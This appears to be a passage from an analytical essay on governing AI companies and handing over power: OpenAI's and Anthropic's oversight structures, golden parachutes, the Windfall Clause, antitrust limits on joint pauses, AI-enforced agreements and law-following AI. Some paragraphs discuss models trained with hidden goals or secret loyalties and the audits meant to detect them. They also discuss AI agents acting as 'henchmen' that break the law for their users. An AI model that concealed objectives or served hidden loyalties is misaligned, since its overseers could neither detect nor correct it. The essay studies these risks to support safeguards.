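More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the work could have continued there. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board had explained may have mattered just as much.

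The board kept its legal power throughout, but using it would no longer get the directors the outcome they wanted. Suppose they valued OpenAI under a new leader at 100, OpenAI with Altman back in charge at 40, and the same staff working at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control, at 10. Then they should have held out only if they thought the chance of the staff staying was greater than one in three. After the employees' letter, they had little reason to think it was that high.

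Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Few leaders have so plainly put stewardship above their institution's survival. But the employees were threatening to continue OpenAI's work outside the board's control, not to destroy it. The House of Lords gave way in 1911 to a threat that the king could carry out without the peers' help, whereas OpenAI's directors could carry out their decision only with the help of the people who opposed it.

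AI could change this balance. OpenAI's staff were able to overrule the board because the company could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of the research, a mass resignation would do much less damage, and a board could dismiss a chief executive without losing the company. But a chief executive who controlled those systems could ignore both the board and the staff.

### The OpenAI Foundation

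OpenAI then set out to change its structure. An early plan would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. Before going ahead, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. It dropped the early plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, its business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. California also obtained a signed memorandum on safety. A committee of the Foundation can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. One of Delaware's conditions is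 that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

The attorneys general are the best example so far of outsiders overruling an AI company. They had leverage because they could block something OpenAI wanted, and some of its investors had made their money conditional on it. That leverage was greatest just before they agreed. If OpenAI broke a condition now, the attorneys general would probably have to sue, which is slower than withholding consent. OpenAI's promise is still firmer than the one Japan's government made to the samurai, because a court that OpenAI does not control can enforce it.

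The Foundation's control over the company is harder to judge because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals but that for such directors it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director of the Foundation only. So is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board meetings without a vote.

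The Foundation also benefits from the profits, because it owns a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Its directors could sincerely believe that this money would do more good than the delay.

In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. That decision stands unless the committee steps in to change it. OpenAI attributed the slowdown of its Astra model in August 2026 to its own safety framework, so the episode did not show whether the committee could stop a release the company wanted.

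### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to separate oversight from profit more completely. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its board. The trustees choose their own successors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

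When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it kept the trust but added a special share for its seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | What the holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of most other votes, including those for the other three directors |
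| A | The public, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders can therefore win nearly every general vote even if they sell or give away most of their other shares. If a majority of them cannot agree, their special share follows the public's votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Ordinary investors have little influence either way, which protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits but also removes one possible check on the founders.

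The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but it can be overruled on one of them. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). If the employees sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

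Giving employees this vote makes some sense after what happened at OpenAI. Staff who can overturn a decision by leaving already have a veto, and a formal vote lets them use it without wrecking the company. But most employees presumably own shares, and the trustees do not.

The trust has also had little time to use its majority. Its appointees first filled four seats in April 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Trust Now Holds Board Majority After Novartis CEO Appointment*. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by late October, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). For about five months he could therefore have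 cast the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control, though there may never have been a tie.

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that large enough majorities of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental design. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. When loops read the company's charter in October 2026, it contained no such override. This suggests that the override is in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

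The founders' share probably protects the trust from outside investors, who would struggle to reach a large majority against holders of 50.1%, but not from the founders and investors acting together. A failsafe like this is reasonable if the trustees are foolish or corrupt, but shareholders would be most tempted to use it when the trustees were costing them a lot of money for good reasons.

Nobody has publicly tested any of these rules. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, before the trust's appointees held a majority of board seats, and the trustees may have agreed with the decision.

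### The overseers' interests, information and speed

Outsiders are useful only if they want something different from the institution they oversee. Attorneys general would keep their offices and budgets if OpenAI failed. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, but the trust exists only to oversee Anthropic, and the trust would have much less influence on AI if the company fell behind. A trustee who wants the trust to matter may come to fear losing the race as much as the company does. Even a body that reviews other bodies has an interest in looking useful. The Texas commission advertises savings of $17 for every dollar the state spends on it. Nearly all of its expected savings from 2025 come from its staff's estimate for one prison programme.

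Pay is probably a smaller problem. Anthropic's trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* in The Information. But the other trustees, not the company's managers, decide whether a trustee stays, and someone like Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman who joined in June, has no obvious need for the money.

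Independent information is harder for the trustees to get. They often attend board meetings, and the charter before the share sale entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but they still depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what its models can do. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty in 2023, when they complained that Altman had not been candid with them.

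Expertise can help an overseer notice what is missing. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who drafted the trust described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. OpenAI's Foundation has an advantage here in Kolter and Christiano, who both research AI, though Anthropic's trustees might be better judges of a political crisis.

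OpenAI's design is also faster, at least on paper, because its safety committee can stop a release directly. Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release, it would have to persuade the directors to overrule the managers, or replace the directors with ones who would. By late October the trust had left one board seat empty for about five months, whereas OpenAI released Astra within a month of slowing it down.

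An overseer who can only stop a model from reaching customers might also have no say earlier, when the company is using that model internally to build the next one.

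## Compensation, binding agreements and divided control

Closing dates and outside overseers are meant to work even if an institution opposes them. Other designs are meant to change what the institution wants, by reducing what it gains from keeping control or what it loses by giving it up.

In the simplified model, a ruler who blocks a technology can expect 95, and one who adopts it gets 150 if they stay in office. A designer can change what the ruler gets by holding on, what they get after letting go, or how far they trust the promise of a pension:

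| Change | Value of holding on | Pension after losing office | Ruler's trust in the pension | Highest acceptable chance of losing office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 | – | 37% |
| Pension that the ruler trusts | 95 | 60 | 100% | 61% |
| Pension that the ruler doubts | 95 | 60 | 50% | 46% |
| Less to gain from holding on | 70 | 0 | – | 53% |
| Less to gain, and a trusted pension | 70 | 60 | 100% | 89% |

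### Golden parachutes

A golden parachute is a contract that pays a company's top executives if they lose their jobs after an acquisition. The payment makes giving up control more attractive to them. In *For Whom Golden Parachutes Shine*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the law professor Lucian Bebchuk explains that executives without one may be too reluctant to sell because they would lose their independence, and that they can often derail a sale they dislike.

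*Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2014) tested this on 1,400 to 2,000 American companies at a time, from 1990 to 2007. In an average year, buyers acquired 5.2% of the companies with parachutes and 3.4% of those without. After controls for size, debt, takeover defences and other differences, a company with a parachute was still about a third more likely to be sold.

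Some executives may have negotiated a golden parachute because they already expected a takeover. If that fully explained the link between parachutes and takeovers, the link should be much stronger for new parachutes than for ones several years old. It was about the same for both, so the money probably did change some executives' decisions.

Parachutes also had side effects. When executives had them, buyers paid a premium over the market price that was about four percentage points smaller, perhaps because those executives bargained less hard. Companies with parachutes were sold more often, so their shareholders could still expect slightly more from takeovers overall. But shares in companies that kept parachutes for years returned about 4.4% a year less than shares in companies without them, after adjusting for risk. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that executives who have less to fear from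 a takeover may run the company less well or accept a sale that harms shareholders in the long run. Companies that adopted parachutes were also weaker to begin with, underperforming by 6.9% a year before they did so.

The same side effects could appear in a handover to AI. An executive who gets rich from any sale has little reason to ask whether the buyer will be careful, and a tax agency head with a generous payoff has little reason to report faults in the system that replaces the agency. Payments spread over ten years that stop if the system fails would give both a reason to care, but they would then have to trust whoever pays to keep paying.

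The study is a weak guide to how much compensation a leader needs, because the data record whether a company had a golden parachute but not how large it was. The executives could also rely on a court to enforce the contract, but a ruler cannot.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. It would raise the value of letting go for people who lose their work or influence to AI, and so might give them less reason to block it. In one version, what a company owes depends on its yearly profit as a share of world output:

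| Part of the profit | Share that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If a company earned $5 trillion in 2060 and world output were $268 trillion, it would owe $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018, about 0.06% of world output, was too little.

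The proposed contract guards reasonably well against the most obvious ways of cheating. A company could not escape it by moving profits to a subsidiary, because the contract would cover subsidiaries too. The company also would not gain much by selling its AI to a company that had not signed, because the proceeds would count as profit.

Competition is a harder problem because investors may prefer companies that have not signed, which would put the most public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could give away shares instead of cash and offer new investors a prior claim on the profits. They accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid bad incentives.

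No company has had to make a large payment under such a clause, so the evidence comes from similar promises. The closest is OpenAI's former profit cap, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for the nonprofit. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall contract with an outside charity would be harder to abandon, because the charity could sue.

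### What could compensate a state

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that the clause would also protect AI companies from governments. A government that expected a fair share of a foreign company's windfall would have less reason to seize the company's local business, and other countries that expected a share would object to a seizure.

But money is a poor way to compensate a government for losing power. A government needs the company's promise only if it has lost the power to tax the company, and then it cannot enforce the promise. The amounts may also be too small. The $488 billion in the example is less than the US federal government now collects in two months, and the clause would spread it around the world.

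The people who run a state are easier to compensate, but a promise to them can fail too. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in 2003 during a civil war and took asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and a UN-backed court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for war crimes in Sierra Leone. The sentence was just, but it gave other rulers a reason to doubt offers of asylum. Compensating leaders also does nothing for citizens, who may lose their only protection when a government steps aside.

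A state that fears a rival's AI probably cares more about its own safety than about money. It might accept shared control of the strongest systems, or a say in how others use them, as the House of Lords accepted a power to delay bills.

### Conditions fixed in advance

People find it easier to agree on how to treat the loser when nobody knows who will lose. Suppose five equally strong companies or states compete for a prize of 100, and the struggle wastes 30 of it. Each can expect 14 from competing and 20 from an equal split. Once one of them has a 50% chance of winning, it can expect 35 from competing and will no longer agree to an equal split.

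The Windfall Clause depends on this timing. A company with a 1% chance of owing the $488 billion gives up about $5 billion in expectation by signing, before discounting for the long wait. At a 50% chance, it gives up $244 billion. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that even powerful leaders should want safeguards against coups while they can't be sure they would be the ones to seize power.

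An early promise is worth little if the party who made it can withdraw it later, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Other signatories can help, both by objecting when somebody leaves and by making it less costly to stay. In the earlier example of an AI company, the old product earned 100 and a new one would earn 150, but launching it risked losing everything. Now suppose that each rival outside an agreement has a 30% chance of launching first and making the old product worthless:

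| Rivals outside the agreement | Value of waiting | Highest risk at which launching pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33% |
| 1 | 70 | 53% |
| 3 | 34 | 77% |

Here the agreement works by making it more valuable to keep the old product, which protects the public if the new one is dangerous. To work well, it needs nearly all the leading companies to take part. It also needs a way to check that they have stopped, since each would gain by secretly carrying on.

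### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to stop releasing products may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually hold that agreements to limit output are illegal, whatever the reasons for them.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, because it has no agreement with other companies, but also achieves little. Duties to notify each other, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause more likely to hold, but they would also help to prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

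As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still legally risky, since one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Courts may also reject safety as a justification, as the Supreme Court did in 1978 when engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public.

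In September 2026 four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies colluded to slow AI down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

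Public support for an idea is much less than a detailed agreement about who will stop what, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, and even a weak case can take years, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid safety talks that a court would eventually have allowed.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in the essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

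Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, and describes the exemption that companies sought as broad.

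Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for rules that restrict competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the companies' request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

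The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that protects the public would also protect the companies' existing products from newcomers. Legislation would deal with both worries. If Congress ordered every developer to stop at certain thresholds, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies that want safety more than protection from competition should be willing to support such a law even if it gives them no say over the thresholds.

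### Agreements that AI enforces

The Sherman Act would not stop two governments from agreeing on a pause and imposing it on their companies. They would instead face the commitment problem, since no court can force a powerful state to keep its word. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) raises the possibility that AI could do so. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, for millions of years. The argument has three parts:

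1. People could store a very detailed record of the goal. Digital error correction and copies in many places would keep it intact.
2. AI systems could do all of the institution's work, so it would not depend on staff with interests of their own. If a system's goals began to drift, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original, or let many copies vote.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, no opponent on Earth could stop it.

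Voting works well against random errors. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of five copies will misjudge it less than 1% of the time. Voting does not correct an error in the original, because every copy would share it.

This design changes how far people trust promises. The earlier buyout failed because the challengers could not guarantee a payment of 70. An AI system that could force them to keep paying would make that offer credible.

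To do this, the system would have to be stronger than the challengers, and whoever controlled it would then be the real ruler. Both sides would also have to trust the system before it had a track record. The argument assumes that people will have learned to align AI reliably, which they have not yet done, and it addresses only what is feasible, not what is likely.

An incumbent could use the same technology to stay in power. A government with a 5% chance of losing office each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI enforcement cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that 8% would rise to about 95%. *AGI and Lock-in* itself warns that stable institutions with badly chosen goals could pose an existential risk by permanently ruining humanity's future.

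A right to amend the agreement would reduce this danger, but it would also weaken the promise. If the challengers could amend it alone, the ruler would be no better protected than before. Also requiring the ruler's consent would let the ruler block every later reform. An agreement that expires after 30 years might be a tolerable compromise, because it would protect the people who gave up power but not their successors.

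The nearest thing in use today to a self-enforcing agreement is the smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that makes payments automatically. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a smart contract on the Ethereum network and took about $50 million. Most of the network then adopted a software change that reversed the theft. The reversal was popular, but it showed that an automatic agreement binds people only as long as those who run the network's computers accept it.

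### Sharing access and checking for hidden loyalties

An institution gains less from keeping control of an AI system if others can also use, inspect or stop it. Dividing control in this way may also make promises easier to trust, because whichever party gained the most power would be less able to take everything.

Davidson and colleagues propose giving different groups access to different AI abilities. They say companies should give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, as OpenAI partly did when it limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The companies' employees and outside auditors should have access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can secretly use it to corrupt the next model. AI that gives strategic advice should usually be widely available, and if that is too dangerous, all major political parties should still have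 it. Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but few people should have access to it.

The main objection to wider access is that it gives more people the chance to misuse or steal a dangerous system. For something like weapons design, a few mutually suspicious overseers are probably safer than either one user or thousands.

Armed forces could also buy from several suppliers. If three suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty, the chance that all three had done so would be 0.1%. If all three had used the same company's AI to design their products, that chance could be as high as 10%. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the suppliers to rely on different AI developers.

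An audit for secret loyalties examines a model, its training data and the code that trained it. Developers can make the audit easier by giving different teams control of different stages of training. They can also record a digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the finished model. This would reveal any change made after they recorded it, but not earlier corruption.

Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data. The experiment shows why auditors need such access, but the model was much weaker than today's and was not designed to defeat a determined search.

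A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but think that some would be hard for one person to remove and that others might prevent the opportunity from arising. They are especially hopeful about contracts that give both a government and an AI company a veto over dangerous uses. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic for insisting on such limits is discouraging.

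### AI that refuses unlawful orders

People sometimes refuse to carry out a ruler's orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Soviet special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Machine soldiers built to obey one person would have removed the risk of refusal.

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, and three co-authors proposed a replacement for it in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that developers should design AI agents, especially those that do government work, to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. An AI that refuses unlawful orders makes holding on to power less valuable only to leaders who would need to break the law to keep it.

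A leader who controls the legislature or the courts can change what the law requires, as Hitler did after the Reichstag gave him its powers in 1933. Laws also leave many things unrestricted. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would be compatible with a law-following AI, but Anthropic feared that mass surveillance might be among the lawful uses. Officials also sometimes serve the public by refusing orders that are legal but wrong, whereas an AI trained only to follow the law would carry them out.

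Developers would also have to decide what the AI should do when a commander's order conflicts with the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that trains its robots to obey both the law and their commander without specifying which takes priority. The robots might then follow an illegal order from the head of state. Specifying the priority and having outsiders test the robots before deployment would help, but no government has yet relied on such a system during a real attempt to seize power.

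### Intelsat

A state that leads in a technology can agree in advance to give up some of its control. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), an American company, managed the system and held 61% of the votes. The agreement reserved up to 17% of the votes for countries that joined later. Existing members would give up votes in proportion to their shares, so the American share could fall to about 51% but no lower.

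The founders also treated these terms as temporary and set a timetable for negotiating permanent ones. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board. Comsat gradually handed management over to Intelsat's own staff, and by the 1980s the American share was about a quarter.

The temporary terms made the agreement easier for both sides to accept. The United States kept a majority while its lead was greatest, and the other members knew they would get another chance to bargain. In the simplified model, this reduced what the United States would lose by giving up control and gave the others a reason to trust that American control would not be permanent. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the agreement did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other, since the Soviet Union stayed outside and later founded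 a rival system.

The United States also needed partners, because a satellite telephone call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France, and the French government decided whether there would be one. A country with transformative AI may need much less from others, apart from specialised chips and the machines that make them. Satellites also did not threaten the American government's existence, and American companies continued to build most of Intelsat's early satellites.

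An AI version of Intelsat would therefore have to begin while the leading country still needed other countries' chips, money or customers. It would also need to set a date for replacing its temporary terms, early enough that the leader could not build an AI that made its partners unnecessary before then. Intelsat took nearly nine years to move from its temporary agreement to its permanent one.
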